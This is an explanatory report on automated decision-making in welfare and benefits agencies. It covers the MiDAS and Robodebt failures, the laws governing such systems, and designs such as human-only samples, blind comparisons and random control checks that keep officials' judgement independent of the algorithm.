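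Claimants who replied could still be found to have committed fraud, because certain multiple-choice answers led to that finding even if the claimant also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. Fraud depends on intent, and MiDAS had no means of determining it. The program usually made its findings at night, then sent out the notices and demands for payment. If people didn't pay, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

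A consulting firm had advised the agency to let MiDAS only recommend decisions and have an examiner review each one, but the agency didn't follow this advice. The proposal also weakened that review by requiring an examiner who disagreed with the system to get a manager's approval. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh. Given what followed, that hesitation was probably one of the agency's better safeguards.

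In 2017, the state finished reviewing the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| Who handled the case originally? | Cases reviewed | Share of fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
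| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

Together, these percentages imply that the state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 percent. For the computer's decisions, 85 percent is a better error rate to use than the 93 percent that many accounts of MiDAS repeat, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests, but doesn't prove, that investigators prevented many errors. Nothing indicates that the agency assigned cases to investigators at random, and the cases it referred to them may have been stronger to begin with. Staff could also apply the same logic trees as the computer, in which case a human did the work without exercising judgement. Even with an investigator involved, 44 percent of the findings were wrong.

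Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, an examiner looked at her file and opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer it, and later admitted under oath that she had deleted some of the agency's emails. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The state reconsidered her case in 2017, after settling another lawsuit.

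In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so the reversal rate understates how well MiDAS found overpayments. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimant hadn't earned them in the weeks she claimed benefits. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a data import problem also meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

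In Michigan, appeals exposed very few such errors, so an agency may not be able to rely on appeals for the new human decisions that its model needs. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7 percent of the total, while most of the findings that nobody appealed were wrong. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline. Those who did get the letters received two different notices with the same title and form number.

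MiDAS's records would also have made bad training data. If a developer had used the uncorrected fraud findings as labels, about 70 percent of the labels would have been wrong, and the model would have learned partly to predict who doesn't answer questionnaires. The developer couldn't reliably have kept only the human decisions either. In another plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions, but the log shows "batch", which marks an automatic step, beside changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

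The state refunded more than $20.8 million after the review. In 2024, a court approved a further settlement of $20 million for about 3,000 people. Carr describes claimants who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for welfare overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, also applied fixed rules and was not trained on past decisions. The royal commission that investigated it described its automation as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

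Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's data gave income for the whole year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the Robodebt scheme divided the yearly income by 26 and raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported. Suppose a woman is unemployed and on benefits for the first half of the year, and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job and earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or 26,000 in total. Robodebt averages this to 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work.

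The average is a reasonable way to decide whom to ask for payslips, and an official who looked at this woman's payslips would have seen the mistake at once. Robodebt and MiDAS both went wrong by treating a reason to check a case as the result of the check. The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during Robodebt's online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Allens Hub (2023), a centre for technology law in Sydney, observed that there was no working appeals process, so people had little chance of reaching a human afterwards either.

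Sources differ on how many people the scheme affected. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account with references, reports 453,000 people affected and 1.7 billion Australian dollars in claimed debts, while Information Age writes that 526,000 people received debt notices. At its peak in 2017, the scheme sent 20,000 notices a week. A caseworker who misunderstood how to calculate income could have harmed only the people in her own caseload, a far smaller number.

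The scheme was already facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The delay suggests that detecting an error isn't enough if the people in charge don't want to act on it. The commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it.

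Robodebt was supposed to save 1.5 billion dollars, but the Greens cite the commission's conclusion that it cost the government a net 565 million. The government has since agreed to pay victims another 475 million dollars, subject to court approval, which would bring repayments and compensation to 2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The inquiry also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

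### The case for full automation

These failures don't show that an official should decide every case. Marta's landlord would drop the eviction only if the money arrived by Friday, and a system that approved her claim within minutes would have met his deadline. Automation is also cheaper. If a routine claim takes a caseworker 20 minutes, 6,000 of them take 2,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The system also gives identical claims the same answer.

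The case for full automation is strongest when the law is a formula and the agency has reliable facts to put into it. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* mentions software that calculates a rate of payment this way. Allens Hub considers automation best suited to prescriptive rules, and notes that most government decisions require some discretion. Retraining or freezing isn't an issue for a formula, because a programmer can change the amount when parliament does. If officials reviewed each calculation, they would mostly add delay and typing errors.

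MiDAS and Robodebt both applied simple rules to official data, but neither fits this description. MiDAS had to determine whether someone meant to deceive the agency, which isn't a matter of arithmetic, and Robodebt used a yearly average in place of a record of fortnightly income. Before automating a rule, an agency therefore needs to check whether the rule is enough to decide the question and whether the data contain the facts the rule refers to.

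Models that learn from officials' judgement need stronger justification. They are most defensible for approvals in a stable field where officials almost always agree and a wrong approval is easy to correct. Even there, as the rent law example shows, the agency needs some new human decisions to tell whether the field is still stable.

People may also object to an automated decision that is correct. Slosser acknowledges in his Verfassungsblog article that a standard explanation might satisfy someone who trusts the official behind it, but might not if it came from a machine. This matters most for refusals, which is a reason to automate approvals first.

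### What the law allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Government agencies will usually need the third exception, so a legislature has to permit the automation.

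In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a human make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The court held that producing such a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned two companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when a government agency's caseworkers use the agency's own score. But it suggests that courts will look at how much the score determines the outcome. Records of how often caseworkers depart from the score, and why, could become legal evidence as well as training data.

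The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on automating significant decisions with permission to do so, provided that people are told about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims involve. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". An official who approves whatever the system recommends may not meet that standard.

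A right to human review protects the person who uses it, but the resulting reviews are a poor source of new labels. As in Michigan, the people who request a review are not a random sample, and people the system wrongly approved will rarely do so.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four impact levels. It lets systems at the lower two levels decide without direct human involvement and requires a human to make the final decision at the upper two. The visa triage is at the second level, so although an officer makes the final decision on every file, the directive doesn't itself require this. The directive also requires departments to monitor their systems' results, which could reveal drift if the monitoring includes independent decisions by officials.

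Australia's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published business rules that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Michigan went further on the problem it had faced and prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

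The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals explicitly with feedback loops. It classifies many systems for deciding on public benefits and visas as high-risk. Article 14 requires their developers to make effective human oversight possible, which includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias and letting them override the system. Article 14 doesn't require a human decision in every case. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

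These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce them in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to benefits and visas, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

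Even then, the Act will have gaps. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only applies rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a system like MiDAS or Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR and Canada's directive both apply to systems with fixed rules. The Act's Article 15 is easiest to apply to a system that updates itself while in use. A city that retrains its model once a year and installs the result as a new version could argue that its system doesn't continue to learn, even if the old version produced every label in the new training data.

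## How can officials and an algorithm decide in parallel?

To avoid training a model on its own answers, an agency has to keep officials deciding some cases without it. The agency can divide the cases between officials and the model, or have both work on the same case and control what the officials see.

### Splitting the caseload

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen and colleagues propose randomly dividing cases between a machine and caseworkers. For example, the machine might draft 80 percent of the decisions and the caseworkers the rest. An experienced official then finalises every draft, and the office regularly retrains the model on all the final decisions. The caseworkers' share is a human-only sample, meaning randomly chosen cases that officials decide without seeing the algorithm's output.

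The office chooses these cases by lot, so they include the same mix of routine and difficult claims as the cases the algorithm decides. If doctors start to diagnose an illness differently, some of the affected families will reach a caseworker who can recognise the change, and her decision gives the model a training label it couldn't have produced itself. Olsen and colleagues also expect caseworkers to pay more attention if they know their decisions keep the system up to date.

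The caseworkers may still be less independent of the algorithm than they seem. They look up earlier decisions on similar cases, and after a year most of the recent ones will have started as machine drafts. The office can reduce this problem by marking whether a person or the algorithm drafted each decision, so that caseworkers can look for precedents written by people.

Both of Olsen and colleagues' designs are proposals, but agencies have used lotteries to divide related work, as in the Los Angeles trial of patrol maps. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts randomly received case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The experiment tested how to assign cases,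 not how to decide them, but it shows that an agency can run such a lottery during its normal work and find that the algorithm does worse than its managers.

### How quickly does the model learn a new practice?

Suppose caseworkers used to approve 40 percent of claims and, after a change in medical knowledge, now approve 60 percent. The model still drafts approvals for 40 percent. Caseworkers decide 20 percent of the claims, and the senior official accepts every machine draft. The approval rate in the new training data is then:

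0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 percent

Suppose also that the office retrains the model on the latest decisions only, and that the model approves the strongest claims until it reaches the approval rate in its training data. The retrained model approves 44 percent of claims. In the next round, the overall approval rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 44, or 47.2 percent.

| Round of retraining | Approval rate with 20 percent human-only cases | Approval rate with no human-only cases |
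| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| First | 44 percent | 40 percent |
| Second | 47.2 percent | 40 percent |
| Third | 49.8 percent | 40 percent |
| Fourth | 51.8 percent | 40 percent |

Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − h, where h is the share of human-only cases. The 20-point gap halves in about three rounds if that share is 20 percent, about seven if it is 10 percent, and about 14 if it is 5 percent. With no human-only cases, the model does not change and the gap stays at 20 points.

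The senior official can speed this up by correcting outdated drafts. If she corrects a quarter of them, each round multiplies the gap by 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and about 7 points remain after two rounds. Keeping old data in the training set slows the process. If the set also contains five earlier years of equal size, the first round raises the model's approval rate to only 40.7 percent.

The result can be much worse if the model uses a fixed threshold. Suppose all the claims look identical in the database, so the model scores each one 0.40 and, with a threshold of 0.5, refuses them all. Caseworkers approve 60 percent of the fifth of claims they decide, which is 12 percent of the total. The retrained model then scores every claim 0.12, which is further from current practice than before. More rounds don't help, because the model's refusals outnumber the caseworkers' approvals every time.

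Both problems come from pooling all the decisions. If seniors accept most drafts unchanged, the office should train the model on the human-only cases alone, or at least give them much more weight. In the example, the model would learn the 60 percent rate in one round. With 10,000 claims a year, the human-only sample contains 2,000, enough to estimate the overall approval rate to within about 2 percentage points. The sample is much less useful for rare cases, since the office would have only about six human-only decisions for an illness that appears in 30 claims a year. The office could send more of those claims to caseworkers and adjust their weight in training.

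### The administrative Turing test

In Olsen and colleagues' second design, a caseworker and a machine each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing who wrote which, and finalises the more convincing one. The office then retrains the model on her final decision. The design is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test machine intelligence by asking a judge to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. *What's in the Box?* suggests double drafting for about 10 percent of cases, and would allow machine drafting only where officials can't immediately tell the machine's drafts from a caseworker's.

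When a caseworker and an algorithm draft separate answers to the same case and a senior official chooses between them, each case produces two independent answers and a choice, which is more information than a split caseload provides. The office should save both drafts, since the caseworker's original answer is a human-only label even if the senior official rejects it. The final decision is not a human-only label, because the senior official has read the algorithm's draft.

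In their Verfassungsblog article, Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt acknowledge that using today's explanations as the standard could make agencies less willing to improve them. If caseworkers' refusals are vague boilerplate, a machine can pass the test by writing equally vague refusals.

Senior officials may also recognise the machine's drafts. A standard format helps disguise them, but a machine may still write longer paragraphs or never make a typing error. The office can ask the senior official to guess which draft the machine wrote after each choice. If she can't tell, she should be right about 200 times in 400 pairs, and rarely more than 220 times. Having to choose between two drafts makes it harder for her to approve whatever arrives, although a busy official could always pick the first one. The office should randomise the order and check whether position affects her choices. It could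 also occasionally include a draft with a deliberate error, and make sure that no such draft reaches an applicant.

The most serious objection is that the more convincing draft may be wrong. A language model can write a page of fluent reasons from an outdated file, while a caseworker writes two lines about a new diagnosis she confirmed by phone. Suppose the two drafts disagree in 100 cases, and the caseworker is right in 60 of them. If the senior official prefers the machine's style and picks its draft 70 percent of the time, regardless of which draft is right, she decides 46 cases correctly, compared with 60 if she always chose the caseworker's draft. She also picks 42 wrong machine drafts, which enter the training data as wrong labels.

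Critics also object that a black-box model can't explain a legal decision because it has no motives for its reasons to express. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that the law requires the institution's justification, not anyone's personal motives. They add that people also tend to invent explanations for their decisions afterwards. This is a good argument that machine-written reasons can count as legal reasons, but it doesn't help a senior official find out which of two drafts has the facts right. Slosser and Olsen themselves want institutions to guard against persuasive but false explanations. The senior official could check the disputed facts in the file, or with the applicant, before reading either draft's reasoning. When the drafts reach different results, the office could also ask a third official to investigate the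 case.

### A blind comparison in Colorado

Colorado's unemployment agency has tried something close to the administrative Turing test on past claims. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool to help adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, write follow-up questions for workers and employers (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). They trained a small language model on 46,000 examples built from questions by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, after a larger model had improved the wording. By selecting whose questions to use, the agency also chose which officials' habits the tool would learn.

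Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs, using the tool every other week. The agency gave each claim to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Six reviewers, mostly from the agency's quality team, then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing where they came from. The pairs also included questionnaires written by the model alone and those the agency had originally sent.

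| Comparison | What did the reviewers prefer? |
| --- | --- |
| Adjudicator with the tool, or adjudicator alone | No clear difference |
| Adjudicator with the tool, or model alone | Adjudicator with the tool |
| Model alone, or original questions | Model in 54 percent of pairs, original in 31 percent |
| Adjudicator alone during the trial, or original questions | Adjudicator during the trial in 56 percent of pairs, original in 26 percent |

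If the agency had compared the model only with its old records, the tool would have looked like an improvement. The result for the model alone rests on just 90 pairs, though, and could be due to chance. Adjudicators working without the tool during the trial also did better than the old records, perhaps because they were more skilled than average, had more time, or took more care knowing that researchers were watching. An agency therefore needs to compare the model's decisions with new human decisions made under the same conditions, rather than relying on old records.

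All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved them only four seconds per questionnaire on average. They edited most of its drafts and left 22 percent unchanged. The tool may have helped weaker adjudicators more, since reviewers clearly preferred the assisted questionnaires of two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they might have missed.

The trial shows that an agency can organise blind comparisons. However, the reviewers judged only which questions would be better to send, not whether anyone received the right decision on their benefits. Magesh and colleagues used an openly available model from the Llama 3 family because the data had to stay inside the agency's own computing environment. A newer model might do better.

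### Prospective benchmarking

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose "prospective benchmarking", in which US agencies reserve a random set of cases for ordinary human decisions whenever they adopt an AI tool. If the tool only assists officials, they still decide every case but work without it on the reserved ones. The Social Security Administration, which runs federal disability benefits, uses a system called Insight to flag possible errors in draft decisions. It could, for example, turn Insight off for randomly chosen cases and compare the results. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, could have its staff investigate some cases without risk scores.

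The practical argument for assigning cases by lottery is that agencies often can't tell from their existing data whether a tool works. To evaluate the grouping of similar cases, the Social Security Administration compared offices that had volunteered to do it with offices that had declined. If the volunteers made fewer errors, the reason could be the grouping or more committed managers. A lottery removes this problem because the tool is the only systematic difference between the two groups of cases.

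Engstrom and Ho see several other uses for the reserved cases, which officials decide without the algorithm. The agency can use them to detect drift and to check whether people have learned to get around the model. It can also use them as a standard for judging a contractor's system, even if the contractor won't disclose how it works. Deciding these cases also keeps enough officials in practice to run the program without the tool.

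The legal argument for benchmarking starts from a gap in US administrative law. An agency can publish a tool and invite comments before using it, but at that point nobody knows how it will perform. A court that reviews the tool later can read the decisions the agency made with it, but has no record of what officials would have decided without it. Benchmarking creates that record, so the court can compare the two.

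Engstrom and Ho suggest four ways to introduce benchmarking. Congress could require it, or tell courts to defer more to agencies that do it. Courts could treat the use of an unbenchmarked system as "arbitrary and capricious", the standard under which they set aside poorly reasoned agency decisions, but people who sue must first overcome limits on what courts may review. The President could order agencies to benchmark. Agencies could do so voluntarily, but Engstrom and Ho doubt that many will, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures. They give the example of Sunnyvale, a California city once famous for measuring its own performance, which changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell.

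A later article, *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), argues that existing law probably already requires some testing of AI in benefit programs. When US courts decide how much protection a person is owed before losing a benefit, they weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss and the government's interest, including cost. An agency that has never measured its tool's errors doesn't know the risk of a wrongful loss. The article also argues that adopting a tool without examining its accuracy could be arbitrary and capricious.

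This reading of the law is reasonable, but a duty to benchmark is not established. Ho and colleagues concede that courts generally hesitate to make agencies conduct evaluations, and they don't want a full randomised trial for every tool. They also take seriously the objection that the duty would cover only new systems, leaving agencies free not to test error-prone human ones. Missouri's food assistance agency was so short of staff that applicants struggled to get a required interview, and it then refused them for missing it. If testing is too burdensome, agencies may keep systems like that. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest lighter requirements for small pilots. They would also let agencies without data on human accuracy collect them while introducing the tool, as a human-only sample does.

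The reserved decisions have weaknesses too. Even with Insight turned off, officials who have used it for years may look mainly for the errors it flags and miss the problems it misses. The agency can assign some of these cases to people who learned the job before Insight was introduced. Officials who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to outperform the tool, while those who like it may imitate it. Engstrom and Ho recommend reviewing cases in teams, and point out that unusually thorough work can at least improve the model later. They do not specify how many cases to reserve, how often to repeat the exercise or who decides when to withdraw a tool.

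Douglas County's child welfare trial came close to this design, because random assignment determined which reports teams could assess with a score. Canada's blind check also came close, but it covered only files that the model had approved.

### Running the model silently

Before Marta's city shows anyone a score, it can run the model on every new claim and store the results where caseworkers can't see them. The caseworkers decide as usual, so the city gets a human-only label for every claim, along with a prediction made before the decision. This is a stricter test than using old files, because the developer can't adjust the model to decisions that don't exist yet.

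Silent running is also the safest design for applicants, since the model has no effect on them. But it saves no work, so it suits a trial of a few months better than permanent use. It can't show how caseworkers will react to the scores, or how applicants will behave once they know about the model. It also doesn't solve the selective labels problem.

The advantage shrinks when a city replaces one model with another. If caseworkers see the old model's scores but not the new one's, their decisions no longer reflect human judgment alone, and the new model may look better simply because it resembles the old one. The city would also need to hide the old scores in some cases.

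Amsterdam's first test of Smart Check resembled silent running, but investigators re-examined only the flagged applications, so the test couldn't show what the model had missed.

Silent running can be hard to defend when a score might indicate immediate danger. If a hidden model gives a child the highest possible risk score and the hotline screens out the call, the agency has a warning on file that nobody has read. The agency could reveal such scores as soon as the official records her decision.

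### Asking the official first

An agency can follow the same sequence in every case. The official records a decision, the system shows her the score, and she can then change it. The agency gets two labels, her initial and final decisions, and can see which scores changed the outcome. Douglas County's teams worked in roughly this order.

Suppose caseworkers in Marta's city decide 1,000 claims this way and change 60 decisions after seeing the score. The city can train its next model on all 1,000 first views, five times as many labels as it would get from a 20 percent human-only sample. But caseworkers have to work through every claim before they get any help, so the design suits decisions where the agency wants a second opinion but not those where it mainly wants to save time.

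The caseworker's first views are also less independent than decisions made in silent running, because she knows that a score is coming. The design does not show how she would decide if she saw the score from the start, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a model to pass on the cases that officials handle better. This differs from sending officials every case about which the model is unsure, because officials may be just as unsure. Let m(x) be the model's expected rate of error on a claim with features x, h(x) the caseworkers' rate, and c the extra error the city will tolerate to save a caseworker's time. The model should decide the claim itself if:

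m(x) ≤ h(x) + c

The following invented example ignores the cost of time, so c is zero:

| Kind of claim | Model's errors | Caseworkers' errors | Who decides? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady wage, complete records | 2 percent | 4 percent | Model |
| Self-employed, irregular income | 20 percent | 8 percent | Caseworker |
| Important document missing | 30 percent | 32 percent | Model |

The last row shows a limit of the method. The model is slightly better than the caseworkers, but neither should guess when the city can ask for the document. The rule also treats all errors alike, so a city that wants officials to make every refusal would have to add that condition. If the model passes on 3,000 claims and caseworkers have time for only 2,000, the city can raise c to reduce the number to 2,000.

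The city also needs to take its correct answers from later outcomes or careful second investigations, rather than from the caseworkers' decisions. If it uses those decisions as the labels, the caseworkers' error rate is zero by definition, and with c at zero the model will hand caseworkers every claim on which it might disagree with them.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) study a milder version, in which an algorithm sometimes withholds its recommendation so that a person has to decide without it. They cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two together. The combination did best in only 16. In their own online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with the help of randomly assigned algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that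 people follow advice selectively, when they are uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both people without help and any of the algorithms alone.

This is encouraging, but hypothetical hiring is very different from deciding real claims, and the participants weren't officials with years of habits. The research also suggests that a designer should learn from people's mistakes, which requires data on how they decide without help. Once the model starts deferring, the city's caseworkers will decide only the claims it passes on, and the estimate of h(x) for all other claims will become outdated. Learning to defer therefore requires caseworkers to decide a sample of the claims that the model would normally keep, without seeing its output. The model should also run on the claims it passes on, without showing caseworkers the results, in case it has become better at those.

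### Cost and equal treatment

Parallel decisions mean paying for everything twice only if the officials and the algorithm both work on every case, though people often object to them on those grounds. Suppose an office has 10,000 claims a year, a caseworker needs 30 minutes to write a draft, and a senior official needs six minutes to read one.

| Arrangement | Hours of staff time a year |
| --- | --- |
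| Caseworkers draft everything | 6,000 |
| Caseworkers draft 20 percent, machine drafts 80 percent | 2,000 |
| Both draft everything | 7,000 |
| Both draft 10 percent, machine drafts the rest | 1,600 |
| Machine drafts everything | 1,000 |

A 20 percent human-only sample takes 1,000 hours more than using only machine drafts, but still saves 4,000 hours compared with the old system. These savings depend on quick reviews. If seniors spend 30 minutes checking and rewriting each machine draft, the split caseload takes 5,200 hours. In Colorado, editing used up almost all the time that the tool saved, which suggests that this is a realistic risk. An office most needs human-only cases when most of its time savings come from seniors accepting drafts unread.

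A split caseload also treats similar people differently. In the first round of the earlier example, caseworkers approve 60 percent of their claims and the machine 40 percent. Among the 8,000 people whose claims go to the machine, about 1,600 more are refused than if caseworkers had drafted every decision. Two parents with equally ill children could get different answers because one claim was randomly assigned to a caseworker and the other to the machine.

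An agency can defend dividing cases between officials and an algorithm while it doesn't know which decides better, especially since applicants' outcomes already depend on which official gets their file. During this period, a senior official who reads drafts from both can correct some of the differences. Once the comparison shows that one side is wrongly refusing people, the agency can no longer defend the split and should reopen the affected cases, which it can do only if it has recorded whether an official or the algorithm drafted each one. Where a wrong refusal would be hard to repair, silent running or double drafting is preferable, because an official then gives every case full attention.

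An agency can also combine these designs. It might start with silent running, then introduce the tool with a permanent human-only sample and use double drafting for a small share of written decisions.

| Design | Who decides, and what do they see? | New labels | Main cost | What it can't show | Tried in an agency? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split caseload | Senior official finalises one draft per case, from a caseworker or the machine | Human-only drafts for a random share | Less time saved; similar cases may get different answers | How the other side would have decided the same case | As a proposal only; Los Angeles and Peru divided related work by lot |
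| Administrative Turing test | Senior official chooses between two drafts without knowing the authors | Two independent answers and a final choice | Two drafts per case | Whether the more convincing draft is correct | Similar blind test on past claims in Colorado |
| Prospective benchmarking | Officials decide a random share with the tool switched off | Human-only decisions for that share | The tool's benefits in the reserved cases | How officials who had never used the tool would decide | Close versions in Douglas County and Canada |
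| Silent running | Officials decide everything and never see the score | Human-only decisions for every case | No time saved | How officials would react to the score | Partly, in Amsterdam's first test |
| Official first | Official decides, sees the score and may change her decision | First view and final decision for every case | Full human work on every case | How she would decide with the score visible from the start | Roughly, in Douglas County |
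| Learning to defer | Model decides some cases and passes the rest to officials | Human decisions only for the cases passed on | Needs correct answers from another source | Whether officials have become better at the cases the model keeps | Related online experiment, not in an agency |

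## What does checking cases at random add, and what does it cost?

When officials decide some cases without the algorithm, the agency gets an independent view of those cases. A fraud office also needs to know about files that nobody would otherwise open because its model gives them low risk scores. To find out, it must check a random control sample, which is a set of cases picked by lottery regardless of risk score.

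Suppose Marta's city pays benefits to 10,000 people. A model flags 1,000 of them. Investigators check all 1,000 files and find errors in 300. The city now knows that 30 percent of the flags were right, but not how many errors the model missed. If investigators also check 100 people chosen at random from the whole caseload and find errors in 10 of their files, the city can estimate that about 1,000 files have errors and that the flags led to about 30 percent of them.

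Random checks give everyone the same chance of being selected, so the resulting training labels don't depend on tips or an earlier model's selections, as some of Rotterdam's did. Random checks are also harder to cheat, because someone who learns what raises their score in a model can keep it low but can't change their chance of being picked at random.

### The finding is still a judgement

Random selection changes whom investigators check, but not how they decide what counts as fraud. If the lottery picks Marta, an investigator still has to decide whether she meant to hide the 150 euros from her weekend job. Suppose that 10 percent of people in each of two groups have made an honest mistake and nobody has committed fraud. If investigators call a fifth of the mistakes fraud in one group and half of them in the other, the random sample will show fraud rates of 2 and 5 percent.

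People who don't reply cause a similar problem. If 20 of the 100 people in the sample ignore the city's letter and investigators find 8 errors among the other 80, the error rate is 10 percent among those who replied. The rate for the whole sample is 28 percent if the city counts silence as an error, as Michigan's system did, and 8 percent if it assumes the missing 20 had correct files. The city should record these people separately and try to reach them another way.

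Investigators also shouldn't know which files were picked at random. If they expect those files to be in order, they may search them less thoroughly, which would make the model look better than it is.

### What 100 random checks cost

If the city can afford only 1,000 checks a year, every random check replaces a check on a flagged file. Suppose flagged files turn out to be wrong 30 percent of the time and random ones 10 percent. Checking only flagged files yields 300 findings. Moving 100 checks to random files yields:

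900 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.10 = 280

The city gives up about 20 findings, or 7 percent of the total. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the city would drop the flagged files with the lowest scores. If only 18 percent of those files contain an error, it loses 8 findings.

A more serious limitation is how little the city can learn from 100 checks:

| Random checks | Errors found | 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate |
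| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4 percent |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 to 17.4 percent |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3 to 12.0 percent |

If a tenth of the city's claimants belong to a minority group, a sample of 100 will include about ten of them, which is too few to tell whether the group makes hardly any errors or far more than average. The city would need about 700 random checks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 15 percent.

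The city could combine several years of checks, but the law or the applicants may have changed during those years. It could also draw more people from the small group and give each of them less weight in the overall estimate. But this would mean checking members of that group more often than everyone else, which is the kind of inequality the city was trying to detect.

### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

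A British fraud model shows how an agency can use a random control sample, and how much the agency's published results can leave out. New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if they can't wait for their first payment, and they repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used the model to screen these requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

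The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent before DWP pays it, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The model can't decline requests itself, so an employee reviews each one it flags as high-risk and approves or declines it. DWP previously required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, so most people now face a lighter check.

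DWP's model learned from the outcomes of past requests. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the model's training data included fraud referrals, cases that someone had already found suspicious. DWP withholds the details of its datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether it also uses the random checks for retraining.

DWP gives employees a mix of high-risk and control cases, without showing them a risk rating or telling them which cases the model flagged. This is good protection against automation bias, but it may not be complete, because employees could learn to treat every case with suspicion if most of the ones they receive are high-risk.

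### Is the model three times as effective as chance?

DWP claims that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud as a random control group. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives the ratio as 2.9. To calculate it, DWP combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", then compares the share of fraud in this stratified sample with the share among all the requests that the model flagged.

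If the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, the ratio couldn't exceed 2. For example, if employees found fraud in 40 percent of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones, they would find it in 20 percent of the combined sample. DWP must therefore have either weighted the results or sampled the same fraction of each group's requests, but it doesn't say which.

The ratio also doesn't show how often the model's flags are wrong. It would be 2.9 if 2.9 percent of flagged requests and 1 percent of random ones were fraudulent, but also if the figures were 58 and 20 percent. In the first case, about 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

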